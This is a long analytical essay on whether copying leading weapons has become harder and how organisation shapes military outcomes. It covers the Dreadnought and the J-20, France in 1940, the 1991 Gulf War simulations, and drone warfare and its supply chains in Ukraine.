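The Gillis test whether copying has become harder by comparing two rising powers that each tried to match the leading weapon of its day. One was HMS Dreadnought, which was faster than any earlier battleship and had enough big guns to match the firepower of two or three of them. The other was the F-22, a stealth fighter that can fly faster than sound for long periods and combines data from many sensors to find its enemies first.

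| | Germany and the Dreadnought | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's weapon entered service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Growth of the rival's economy | 88% (1890–1916) | 3,092% (1991–2017) |
| Growth of its military spending | about twofold | about tenfold |
| Access to the leader's secrets | limited, and little used | stolen files, a crashed F-117, foreign partners |
| Result, according to the Gillis | equal or better within 3–5 years | still inferior in 2018 |

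Germany started badly. The head of its navy, Alfred von Tirpitz, worried that bigger ships would cost too much and lose him support in parliament, so the navy ignored reports about the British plans and held back work on turbines and long-range gunnery. But it caught up quickly. By 1910–1911 German firms were making modern turbines, and Krupp's six-inch armour was about as strong as eight-inch armour from a British manufacturer. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets, by the count the Gillis use.

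Germany built dreadnought battleships like Britain's but did not win control of the sea. It brought 16 of them to Jutland, and Britain brought 28. Both countries had the technology by then, but Britain could pay for more ships.

China had much more help. The Gillis report that its hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from American defence servers, including designs for stealth fighters. China could also examine an F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and it received technology from Russia, Israel and others. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017. The Gillis judged it inferior to the F-22 because parts of its shape reflected radar too well and its flight software had problems. A stealthy shape flies badly, so software has to make constant small corrections to keep the aircraft under control, and the F-117 could not taxi straight without it.

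The engines were the biggest problem. In a modern jet engine, the gas that drives the turbine is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades. The blades survive because manufacturers grow many of them as single crystals of metal and put tiny cooling channels inside them. A spy can steal a drawing of a blade, but a manufacturer still has to learn by trial and error how to cast thousands of them without flaws. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, but in 2018 the J-20 was still flying with Russian engines or older Chinese ones.

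The Gillis are persuasive about how difficult this was, but their comparison makes China look slower than it was. They measure Germany's three to five years from the appearance of the Dreadnought, but China's twenty years from the start of its own programme. The J-20 entered service 12 years after the F-22. The F-22 also took about twenty years to develop, so China needed roughly as long as the United States.

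They also put China's saving on each aircraft at 14 to 20 per cent, but the prices they cite, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30 per cent. That is still a modest saving given how much China had stolen.

### Critics of the Gillis

The political scientist Robert Farley, writing in The Diplomat, objected that the Dreadnought was easy to copy even by the standards of its day. It combined existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had the idea of an all-big-gun battleship before Britain did but built theirs more slowly. Stealth required new research. Farley thinks precision-guided weapons are a better modern parallel, and he notes that China seems to have mastered them. If he is right, comparing the Dreadnought with stealth aircraft shows that some weapons are harder to copy than others, but it is weaker evidence that copying in general has become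 harder.

Farley also thinks the Gillis neglect law and trade. A state can acquire skills openly by making weapons with a foreign supplier, which may work better than the cyber-espionage that worries Western analysts. Governments also sign treaties against the spread of some weapons precisely because the technical barriers are too low to prevent it. He puts missiles, chemical weapons and even nuclear weapons in this group, and thinks their spread depends mostly on whether governments decide to spend resources on them.

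Farley also pointed out that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, the Gillis replied that second place may be worth little, because a stealth aircraft has to hide from the enemy's best radar and a slightly worse one may be seen first and lose. They accepted that tactics and electronic warfare can partly make up for a worse aircraft, as Serbia showed when it shot down the F-117 in 1999. But they thought China was trying to beat the United States at its own kind of air combat.

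Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated the Gillis' article in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal, *International Security*. The Gillis had cited Horowitz among the scholars who thought that specific military technologies were not difficult to copy. He and the Gillis agree that money alone is not enough, but Horowitz thinks the main difficulty is getting armed forces to change the way they fight, while the Gillis think it is designing and manufacturing the weapons.

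Carriers fit Horowitz's argument better, because Britain could build the ships but fell behind in using them. Jet engines fit the Gillis' argument better, because even the best air force can't make up through training for an engine that needs an overhaul every thirty hours. The engines in China's copy of the Russian Su-27 reportedly had that problem at one point, while the Russian originals could run four hundred hours between overhauls.

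### China's fighters and carriers since 2019

China had only a small number of J-20s when the Gillis wrote. By 2025, outside estimates put the fleet at around 300, well above the 187 operational F-22s the United States built before ending production in 2011. From about 2021, new J-20s used an improved Chinese engine, the WS-10C, instead of Russian ones. A J-20 appears to have first flown with two WS-15s, the more powerful engine China had wanted from the beginning, in 2023. Later reports suggest the WS-15 has gone into production, though outsiders have no reliable figures for its thrust or how long it lasts.

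China now has a second stealth fighter, the J-35, in versions for the air force and the navy, and in December 2024 it flew two new tailless combat aircraft. Meanwhile, US manufacturers had delivered more than 1,200 F-35s to American and allied forces by 2025.

The Gillis cited China's carrier fighter, the J-15, as another example of failed copying. Its engines were so weak that it could take off from a ship only with half its fuel or half its missiles. This was partly because China's first two carriers, *Liaoning* (2012) and *Shandong* (2019), launch aircraft from a ramp. The third, *Fujian*, which entered service in November 2025, has electromagnetic catapults that can launch heavier aircraft. At the time, only one American carrier in service, the *Gerald R. Ford*, had such catapults. In September 2025 the Chinese navy announced that J-35s had taken off from *Fujian* and landed on it.

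China then had three carriers to America's eleven, and its carriers, unlike America's, needed regular refuelling. It had never used a carrier in combat. Horowitz's distinction between having carriers and knowing how to fight with them may therefore matter more now than it did when China was struggling to build them.

The Gillis' main claim has held up fairly well. China could not take a shortcut to a good engine, even with stolen designs and a great deal of money, and it took roughly twenty years of trial and error to get a stealth fighter with an adequate one. Their conclusion that China would not erode American superiority any time soon looks much weaker after seven years, though they did allow that China might eventually succeed. Their theory includes no estimate of how long it takes to build absorptive capacity, so almost any delay is consistent with it.

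No J-20 has fought an F-22, and the most important facts about both are secret. The best recent combat evidence concerns less advanced aircraft. In May 2025 Pakistan used Chinese J-10 fighters against India, and American officials told Reuters that the J-10s had shot down at least two Indian aircraft, including at least one French-made Rafale. The J-10 isn't a stealth aircraft, and the result of a single air battle depends on many things besides equipment. But the reported losses fit Farley's view that China has mastered precision-guided weapons better than stealth.

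### Whether know-how is access or organisation

Tacit know-how doesn't fit neatly under either access or organisation. It exists in teams, routines and training, so it is part of organisation. But for a rival it works like a missing input, because the rival can't buy, copy or steal most of it.

Engineering know-how is also different from organisational capital, and the two can conflict. Horowitz sees an organisation's age as a handicap because long practice makes it harder to change, whereas the Gillis see long practice as the source of the advantage because it is how engineers learn what works. Long practice may make an old aircraft manufacturer the best in the world at building crewed fighters but slow to build cheap drones.

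In a short war, know-how counts as access, because a country that can't make its own jet engines must rely on its stock or on what allies will sell it. Over twenty years, know-how fits better under organisation, because a government can pay people to practise. China did this, and American export controls could not stop it from learning. Controls can still make practice slower and more expensive by withholding the best tools, as they did with Soviet propellers until a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union the machines.

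## France in 1940 and Iraq in 1991: the weapons and the way they were used

Analysts can compare the J-20 and the F-22 only on paper. Two earlier campaigns are better evidence of how much differences in weapons matter in war, because historians know in detail what each side had and how the fighting went. In May and June 1940, Germany defeated France in six weeks with fewer and mostly lighter tanks than the French. In 1991, a US-led coalition with some of the world's most advanced weapons drove Iraq out of Kuwait and lost far fewer soldiers than almost anyone had predicted.

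### French and German tanks

Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940 with about 2,400 tanks. France had about 3,200 on the same front, and the British had several hundred more. About three fifths of the German tanks were Panzer Is, which had only machine guns, or Panzer IIs.

| Tank | Thickest armour | Main gun | Men in the turret | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panzer II (Germany) | about 15 mm, more on some | 20 mm | 1 | usually at least a receiver |
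| Panzer III (Germany) | 30 mm | 37 mm | 3 | usually at least a receiver |
| Panzer IV (Germany) | 30 mm | short 75 mm | 3 | usually at least a receiver |
| Renault R35 (France) | about 40 mm | short 37 mm | 1 | usually none |
| Somua S35 (France) | over 40 mm | 47 mm | 1 | in some |
| Char B1 bis (France) | 60 mm | 47 mm, and 75 mm in the hull | 1 | yes, often Morse only |

The best French tanks were superior to German tanks in a duel. At the village of Stonne on 16 May, a single Char B1 reportedly destroyed 13 German tanks and survived about 140 hits. But its commander, alone in the turret, had to find targets, load, aim and fire while directing his crew. The three men in a Panzer III's turret could divide this work. Their company commander could change the plan by voice over the radio, while a French officer without a radio had to signal to his other tanks with flags.

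French industry could make radios and three-man turrets, so France didn't lack access to them. Its army had instead asked for thick armour and small crews because it wanted tanks to accompany infantry at walking pace. Germany's clearest equipment advantage was in the air, where it had more modern aircraft at the front than the Allies.

### Doctrine and command

French doctrine called for methodical battle, in which senior officers planned each step and artillery bombarded the enemy before each advance. This suited an army of reservists with little training, but it was slow. Around half of the French tanks served in separate battalions that supported infantry. Germany put all its tanks into ten panzer divisions, which also had motorised infantry, artillery and engineers. It expected commanders to act on their own judgement.

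The difference showed at Sedan, on the river Meuse. French planners had assumed that the Germans would need more than a week to bring up enough artillery for a crossing. Instead, German aircraft bombed the defenders for most of 13 May, and infantry and engineers crossed in small boats that afternoon. That evening the French ordered a counterattack with infantry and tanks, but it began only the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing a new bridge. General Heinz Guderian's panzer divisions then turned west, sometimes against orders to wait, and reached the Channel coast on 20 May.

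### The advance into Belgium

The breakthrough at Sedan was so damaging because France's best mobile forces were in central Belgium, where the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, expected the main attack. He had sent them there as soon as the Germans moved, and had also sent the Seventh Army, previously in reserve, towards the Netherlands. Meanwhile, seven of Germany's ten panzer divisions drove through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that the French had defended lightly, and reached the sea, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. Britain and France evacuated about 338,000 men from Dunkirk, without most of their equipment, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

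The German plan was a gamble, because the leading panzer group alone had to move about 41,000 vehicles through the Ardennes on four narrow routes. Its traffic jams were an enormous target for several days, but Allied bombers hardly attacked them. The original plan had put the main attack further north, where it would have met the best French troops. Those troops fought well. Near Hannut in Belgium, French mechanised divisions held up two panzer divisions long enough for the infantry behind them to dig in, and that infantry then beat off the panzers at Gembloux. The historian Ernest May thought it almost inconceivable that France would have collapsed as it did if its leaders had taken the threat from the Ardennes seriously.

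May is probably right that the defeat would not have been so fast or complete without the gamble and Gamelin's misjudgement. Organisation better explains why the French could not recover. They could have survived a breach in the line if reserves had arrived quickly, but Gamelin had sent his main reserve away, and the units nearby took most of a day to carry out the kind of decisions that German officers made in an hour. Neither explanation depends on the Germans having a tank that France could not obtain.

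### Why so few coalition soldiers died in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The Pentagon's *FinalReport Overview* describes the Iraqi army as the fourth largest in the world, with modern Soviet T-72 tanks and long experience of defensive fighting against Iran. The coalition bombed it for six weeks, then began a ground attack on 24 February 1991. Of 795,000 coalition troops, 240 died, or fewer than one in 3,000.

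*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) sought to explain this loss rate rather than the victory. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967 was more than ten times as high, and Germany's against Poland and France was more than twenty times as high. The best published forecast of losses before the Gulf War was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten.

Some Iraqi units could still fight after the bombing. It destroyed about 48 per cent of Iraqi tanks in the area, but less than 24 per cent of those in the Republican Guard, the elite force that did most of the serious fighting. Many conscripts surrendered at the border, but the Guard and some regular armoured divisions fought back. Biddle estimates that they had at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles. In 1967, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli ones. At the same rate,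 1,200 Iraqi vehicles would have destroyed about 160, but they destroyed about 40.

Better tanks can't fully explain this. The US Army's M1A1 had advanced armour, a powerful 120 mm gun and thermal sights, which detect heat and so work at night or through dust. Most US Marine tanks were M60A1s, a 1960s design with none of these. Yet the Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army, both in total and as a share of their tanks, although they too attacked Iraqi armoured divisions that resisted. In exercises in the Californian desert, American units with M1A1s usually lost to a highly trained American force playing an enemy with T-72s. That force practised on the same ground all year, which must have helped.

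The comparison with the Marines tests only ground technology, because the Marines also fought under aircraft that the Iraqis could not challenge. Most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles the Marines destroyed were empty.

Iraqi incompetence alone doesn't explain the Coalition's low losses either, because other armies had suffered much heavier losses while beating badly trained opponents. Biddle mentions the British against the Italians in North Africa in 1941, Israel in 1967, and the Royal Marines against Argentine conscripts in 1982. If incompetence were enough, the Iraqis would have to have been far worse than all these opponents, which nobody had shown. He admits that gaps in skill are hard to measure.

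### The Battle of 73 Easting

His own explanation combines the two. He tested it on the Battle of 73 Easting, where on 26 February three companies of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. Though outnumbered, the Americans attacked head-on. The fighting destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles, while Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one soldier.

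The Iraqis made two especially important mistakes. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles could not stop a tank shell, and on the flat desert they showed the Americans where to shoot. The Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force. After weeks of bombing, many crews had left their tanks for shelters, and some mistook the first explosions for another air raid and stayed in the shelters.

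The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, had reconstructed the battle minute by minute. Biddle could therefore refight it in a computer simulation called Janus and change one thing at a time. The attackers had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions, no warning | thermal sights, control of the air | 2 |
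| None | thermal sights, control of the air | almost 50 |
| No warning | thermal sights, control of the air | 5 |
| Poor positions | thermal sights, control of the air | about 2 |
| Poor positions | control of the air | 39 |
| Poor positions, no warning | control of the air | 16 |
| Poor positions, no warning | neither | 40 |
| Poor positions, no warning | both, but the Americans arrive strung out | more than 25 |

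The first row recreates the real battle and comes close to its result. In the second, the Iraqis dig their tanks in so deeply that only the commander's hatch shows, and drive up to fire only when they see a target. The thermal sights then have nothing to detect at long range, so the fight begins when both sides can see each other. Iraqi losses fall from 86 vehicles to about 30.

Biddle concludes that mistakes do more damage when the enemy has advanced weapons, and the figures support this. With both technologies, the Iraqis' two mistakes saved the Americans almost 48 vehicles. With neither, the same mistakes saved the Americans at most 28, because they still lost 40 vehicles and had only 28 left. A historical comparison also supports his conclusion. In March 1918, serious British errors let the Germans break through and advance 40 miles, but this did not destroy the Allied position, and the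 Germans suffered an estimated 250,000 casualties.

Dupuy's formula, which multiplies weapons by human factors, doesn't capture this well. Under it, removing the thermal sights should multiply American losses by about the same amount whatever the Iraqis do. In the simulation, losses without the sights rose about eightfold when the Iraqis made both mistakes and about twentyfold when they made only one. The exact ratios are unreliable because the starting figure was only two vehicles, but they are far apart.

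By default, the Janus simulation gave the Iraqis American standards of gunnery and maintenance, so the second row describes an almost perfect army rather than the Iraqi army with better-dug positions. The US Army's own simulations used shallower positions and produced much smaller American losses. Biddle also reports no run in which the Americans lacked thermal sights and the Iraqis made neither mistake, so his claim that new weapons make little difference between equally skilled armies has less support than his claim about mistakes.

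### What the critics disputed

Daryl Press thought that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough on its own. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with older equipment defeated an Iraqi counterattack without loss, which suggested to him that skill was enough. At Wadi al-Batin, Iraqi tanks hit American tanks from very close range but could not penetrate their armour, which suggested to him that technology was enough.

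Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replied that Press had explained a one-sided victory, which had happened before, but not the unprecedentedly low loss rate. The Marines at Burqan were defending or striking Iraqis on the move, and both usually bring fewer losses than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 T-72s together scored between four and eleven hits. The Iraqis destroyed four M1A1s there by hitting the thinner armour on their sides or rear, which a skilled enemy would have tried to hit.

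These replies are convincing about casualties, but Press could still be right that the coalition would have won easily with only one of its advantages. In the same reply, Biddle says he suspects that Iraq would have done about as badly with American equipment if it had used that equipment no better than its own. If so, access to the best weapons would not have saved Iraq in 1991. Biddle thinks equipment matters too, since he expects any army with grossly inferior weapons to lose.

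Thomas Keaney gave more credit to air power, as did Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts. They argued that much of the Iraqis' apparent incompetence was due to bombing, which had left them unable to move or coordinate. Biddle replied that the Iraqis moved about five divisions into the Americans' path after the ground war had begun. Bombing also doesn't explain why engineers failed to dig in a tank properly. Biddle added that the Iraqis had been hardly more skilled in their war with Iran, when they faced no serious threat from the air. That last point is less secure, because Caitlin Talmadge found that Iraq's army fought quite effectively in the later years of that war.

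Press (2001) sided with Biddle on this question. *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* called air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" for defeating Iraq and credited the better training and equipment of American and British ground troops. Biddle gives aircraft a larger role than Press does, because fear of them kept Iraqi crews out of their tanks. But his simulations varied only this effect, so they can't show how much it mattered that bombing had also destroyed command posts and communications.

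All three critics complained that Biddle had drawn too much from one short battle. Keaney added that 73 Easting was unusual because the Iraqis had massed there. Biddle pointed out that the simulations took up eight of his article's forty pages, and that the Iraqi force blocking the American advance stretched for more than 80 kilometres, of which the battle covered 15. The Americans won the other battles against that force just as easily. This is a good answer about what happened, but Biddle simulated alternatives only for 73 Easting, so his estimate of what a skilled Iraqi army could have done still rests heavily on one fight in a sandstorm on flat desert.

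Keaney also argued that studying ground weapons against other ground weapons had biased the analysis against finding a revolution in war. In his view, revolutions usually come when different kinds of weapons are used against each other, as when submarines attack surface ships. Biddle replied that this has nearly always happened in war, and that his account includes the effect of aircraft on tank crews.

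Mahnken and Watts instead thought the coalition won with so few losses because of its "situation awareness", its better understanding of what was happening, and because of friction, the military writer Carl von Clausewitz's term for the countless small things that go wrong in war. Biddle agreed that accurate perception matters but saw it as a result of combining skilled people with the right equipment. He thought their theory was too vague to test, and noted that in both battles they described, Burqan and Khafji, the Iraqis had surprised the coalition and still lost badly.

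### The modern system

In his book *Military Power* (2004), Biddle explained more fully what a skilled army does. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he sorted earlier explanations of victory into greater numbers, better technology and force employment (how an army uses its troops and weapons). He argued that since about 1900 firepower had been so deadly that moving troops in masses across open ground was suicidal. By 1918 European armies had found a way to survive it, which he called the modern system.

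Soldiers using the modern system spread out, hide, and move in small groups from cover to cover. While one group moves, others fire at the enemy to keep his head down. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together because each can deal with threats that the others can't. On a larger scale, a defender arranges his forces in depth and keeps reserves, and an attacker concentrates on a narrow part of the front while holding the rest thinly.

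The Republican Guard failed at most of this. The French in 1940 did better in individual battles, but at Sedan they had too little depth and no large reserve. Armies publish these methods in manuals, but they are hard to carry out. Small groups out of sight of their commander need junior leaders who can make decisions, and a ruler who fears a coup may not want officers like that.

The book also includes statistical tests, in which Biddle found that the side with more people, more soldiers or newer weapons won twentieth-century wars not much more than half the time. This is weaker evidence against the importance of technology than it seems, because badly outgunned states often give in without fighting. The wars that happen therefore leave out many of the cases in which better weapons mattered most.

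He also analysed losses and ground gained across many wars and battles. No database recorded how each army had used its forces, so he couldn't test the modern system directly and could only check whether the results followed patterns his theory predicted. The results for ground gained were mixed. The case for the modern system relies more on close studies of single battles, including 73 Easting.

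All this evidence comes from wars in which a soldier who hid well was fairly safe. Biddle accepted in 1996 that future weapons might change that, and some analysts think drones have done so in Ukraine.

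## Drones in the war in Ukraine

Most of the drones over the front in Ukraine are cheap aircraft that a workshop can assemble from commercially available parts. Russia and Ukraine both make them in huge numbers, largely from the same Chinese components, so neither side gains much just by having them. The war is therefore a good test of how much organisation matters when access is roughly equal. At a few points, however, an outsider cut off one side's access to something it needed.

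### From parts to target

A first-person-view (FPV) drone sends live video to its pilot's goggles, and the pilot steers it into the target. It usually has a carbon-fibre frame, four electric motors, a battery, a camera, a video transmitter, a radio receiver and a small circuit board that keeps it stable. Soldiers attach an explosive, often the warhead of an anti-tank grenade. The drone and explosive together cost several hundred dollars.

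Another drone, hovering higher up, usually finds the target, and its crew reports, say, a truck near the front. On the Ukrainian side the report goes into Delta, a shared digital map that combines information from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers. An FPV pilot in a cellar some kilometres back then flies a drone at the truck, while the first drone films the result. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, says a strike can follow a sighting within minutes, sometimes seconds. He was Ukraine's defence minister in 2019–2020, so he knows the system well but isn't neutral.

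Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. One reason is that the radio link weakens as the drone drops towards the ground, where a jammer near the target also works best. But if a drone costs $500 and one in five hits, each hit costs $2,500, still much less than a truck.

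### How long an advantage lasts

Militaries often find a way to counter a new weapon within a year. In June 2022 the United States gave Ukraine HIMARS, a launcher that fires GPS-guided rockets, and by the following summer Russia was routinely jamming the GPS signal. Both sides also jammed each other's drones and changed radio frequencies to avoid being jammed.

In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of FPV drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the video and commands, so radio jammers can't interrupt them. Ukrainian units were flying their own by early 2025, but that did not protect them from the Russian ones. ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* reports that in the summer of 2025 such drones threatened every road into several Ukrainian-held towns, and that Ukraine was hanging nets over its highways.

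Another way to counter jamming is to let the drone finish the attack alone. Scharre (2026) writes that many Ukrainian drones can now fly the last few hundred metres to a target without a pilot. Russia may have gone further. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Russia's V2U drone probably chooses its own targets, since it lacks the parts a pilot would need to control it. Zagorodnyuk is more cautious about autonomy in general and thinks most of the intelligence in drone warfare is still human.

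He measures the cycle of adaptation in months, weeks or even days, which is how long a good unit takes to change a design. Spreading the change across a whole army takes longer, and the two armies have done this differently.

### Ukraine's units, makers and points

In most Ukrainian drone units, the people who fly drones also modify them. Units keep their own repair shops and stocks of parts, and successful changes spread through personal contacts and messaging groups. The most competitive manufacturers stay in constant touch with the units that use their products. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* reports seven Ukrainian drone makers in 2022 and at least 500 in 2026.

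Since August 2025, units have also been able to buy equipment on a state website, Brave1 Market. Forces News' *Inside the military marketplace helping Ukraine replenish its frontline more quickly* describes how a unit films a strike and sends the footage to officials, who check it and award points. The unit then spends the points on equipment direct from Ukrainian manufacturers.

The government can change what units aim at by changing how many points each target is worth. In August 2025 a tank was worth eight points and a drone pilot 25, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Units can now also earn points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuating the wounded. Manufacturers have also benefited, because since January 2026 they have been able to see how many hits their drones score, what kinds of target they hit and how they rank against competitors, according to ArmyInform's *Real-Time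 feedback* (2026).

In the scheme's first year, more than 400 units placed orders worth $1 billion and received about 500,000 items, according to *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The ministry says goods in stock arrive in seven days on average. Ukraine makes roughly four million drones a year, so most must still reach the front by other routes, including ordinary central purchasing.

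Nobody has shown how much the points scheme improves results. The defence minister said about 95 per cent of drone units had joined it by the spring of 2026, which leaves few others for comparison. The most successful units also get the best equipment first, which may partly explain their continued success. The scheme also favours results that a camera can record over others, such as keeping the enemy away from a road.

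Ukraine created a separate military branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in 2024. By March 2026 it had five brigades, nine regiments and twelve separate battalions, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow's Military Modernization*, and ordinary brigades also had their own drone units. The branch has caused some friction. Two Marines' *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* notes that the branch's units usually don't answer to the corps commander in whose area they fight.

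### Russia's centralised answer

Russia also has volunteers and small workshops, but the state has much more control over what gets made and who gets it. Russia set up its best-known drone organisation, the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies, in August 2024 in response to Ukrainian innovation, according to FPRI's *Inside Rubicon* (2026). Rubicon sends detachments of several hundred people to priority parts of the front. They attack supply routes, shoot down valuable Ukrainian drones and hunt Ukraine's trained drone crews, whose deaths do more lasting harm than the loss of a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

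This worked well enough to worry Ukraine. Michael Kofman, an American analyst of the Russian military, says in Hvylya's *15 soldiers per kilometer* that Ukraine started 2025 with big advantages in drones, but that Russia reduced them through better methods and greater numbers. In RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine’s drone warriors* (2025), the researcher Bob Tollast says Ukraine's semi-autonomous units did very well against an enemy with no advanced drone operation. He thinks they now need a clear central plan to counter Rubicon.

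Success in 2025 did not bring Russia a decisive breakthrough, and Rubicon has been hard to expand. FPRI finds that the unit's growth is lowering the quality of its recruits and straining support at the front. In late 2025 Russia made Rubicon the core of a new drone branch. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps claimed that Russia withdrew Rubicon units from northern Donetsk in September 2026 after heavy losses (Rannou, 2026, *Ukrainian forces strike Russian elite 'Rubicon' drone unit deployment site*).

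Ukraine's looser system seems better at finding new methods, while Russia's seems better at concentrating on one that works. But the two systems have become more alike, since Ukraine's points scheme lets the central government set priorities.

### How far to trust the figures

Most of the numbers come from the Ukrainian or Russian government or from people close to them. The table includes official Ukrainian claims, taken from The Odessa Journal and the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*, and outside estimates from the Australian Army Research Centre and *America's Drone Delusion* (2025).

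| Figure | Period | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,000 drones made in Ukraine | 2022 | Australian Army Research Centre |
| 4 million drones made in Ukraine | 2025 | Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian minister |
| 4.5 million FPV drones a year made in Ukraine | 2025 | Australian Army Research Centre |
| Capacity for 7 million drones a year in Ukraine | 2026, projected | Irregular Warfare Center |
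| Over 1.5 million drones made in Russia | 2024 | President Putin (Russian claim) |
| Nearly 820,000 Russian targets hit, over 240,000 soldiers killed | 2025 | Ukrainian officials (Ukrainian claim), in The Odessa Journal |
| Over 80% of Russian casualties due to drone units | early 2026 | Zagorodnyuk |
| Up to 70% of casualties due to small drones in some sectors | late 2025 | *America’s Drone Delusion* |
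| Up to 70% of equipment losses due to drones | 2026 report | Ukraine's commander-in-chief (Ukrainian claim), via Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service |

The claimed hits are at least consistent with the production figures. Four million drones and 820,000 hits make about one hit for every five drones, close to the bottom of Watling and Reynolds's range. This is only a rough check, because some drones carry cameras rather than explosives and others fly many missions.

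Ukrainian and outside estimates agree that drones now cause most casualties along much of the front. These estimates probably overstate the drones' share somewhat, because drones, unlike artillery, film their own hits, and because a drone may kill a soldier whom a shell has already wounded.

### Parts from China

Kasapoglu notes in *Ukraine's Drone War* that Ukraine's drone industry relies heavily on China for sensors, motors, battery cells and rare-earth elements. The rare earths go into the motors' magnets. Russia buys many of the same parts, and both sides buy Chinese optical fibre. Ukrainian drones struck Russia's only optical-fibre factory, at Saransk, in spring 2025, which made Russia more dependent on Chinese supplies.

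Attempts to restrict the drone trade have had limited effect. The Chinese company DJI, which makes the small camera drones that both armies use for reconnaissance, stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both kept buying its drones through intermediaries. China tightened its export rules on drones and parts in 2023 and 2024. In May 2025, President Zelensky complained that China had stopped selling DJI's Mavic drones to Ukraine but not to Russia. China denied this. Ukrainian drone production kept growing throughout this period.

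China did more damage when it targeted a single company. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American firm that had supplied drones to Ukraine, and cut off its battery supply. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone for several months while it looked for other suppliers.

Ukrainian firms have started making more parts themselves, and in March 2025 one of them delivered a thousand FPV drones that it said contained only Ukrainian components. But replacing a circuit board is much easier than replacing China's refineries for rare earths. China has never seriously tried to cut off all supplies to either side, so the war doesn't show whether better organisation could make up for losing those supplies.

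### Who may use Starlink

Ukraine's army has used Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, since the first weeks of the invasion. Zagorodnyuk says that broadband at the front allowed Delta to spread. Parts can pass through middlemen, but a Starlink terminal has to contact SpaceX's network every time it works, so SpaceX can switch it off.

In September 2022 Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian advance that autumn. A Ukrainian military official told Reuters that troops lost contact and failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine retook the town a few weeks later.

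Russia never had permission to use Starlink, but its forces got terminals through other countries and put some on long-range drones, so that pilots could use live video to steer the drones deep inside Ukraine. In February 2026 Ukraine registered its own terminals, and SpaceX disconnected the unregistered ones. That month Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, Kahn credits this largely to more drone operations, while other analysts pointed to the sudden loss of Russian communications. Both probably helped, and the timing makes their effects hard to separate.

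Ukraine then had a similar problem. During 2026 it greatly expanded its drone strikes on targets 35 to 300 kilometres behind the front. Kyiv Independent's *'Over 30 killed'* reported at the end of November that unexplained restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, in Russian-occupied territory were threatening this campaign. Ukraine had the drones, crews and targets, but it depended on SpaceX for the connection.

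### Continuity or revolution

Stephen Biddle thinks the war in Ukraine fits his theory that force employment explains most of what happens in battle. In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), he compares the war's losses with those of earlier wars. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half. Germany lost 113 per cent of its starting number in 1943 alone, and few people concluded that the tank was obsolete.

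He also estimates that Ukrainian artillery, using drones to find targets, had caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred shells. The figure was about three in the Second World War and two in the First, so he sees steady improvement rather than a sudden jump. He thinks armies kept losses down by spreading out, hiding and taking cover.

Biddle's calculation assumes that artillery caused 85 per cent of Russian casualties, which was a reasonable guess in 2023 but is far too high now that drones cause a larger share. This weakens his numbers more than his main argument, since troops could in principle adapt to drones as they did to shells. But the adaptations have become more extreme. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* describes vehicle movement within 15 kilometres of the front as difficult to impossible. A few soldiers can still creep forward, but tanks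 can hardly follow to exploit a breach.

Zagorodnyuk thinks the use of drones in Ukraine is a military revolution. By his definition, a revolution occurs when new technology makes established methods so unreliable that forces using them can't compete. His best example is that Western armies expect to move safely once their fighters control the sky, but an army can now drive off enemy jets and still face hundreds of small drones overhead. In CFR's *Autonomous Ukraine*, Michael Horowitz also says that drones in such numbers are "fundamentally transforming" how countries fight.

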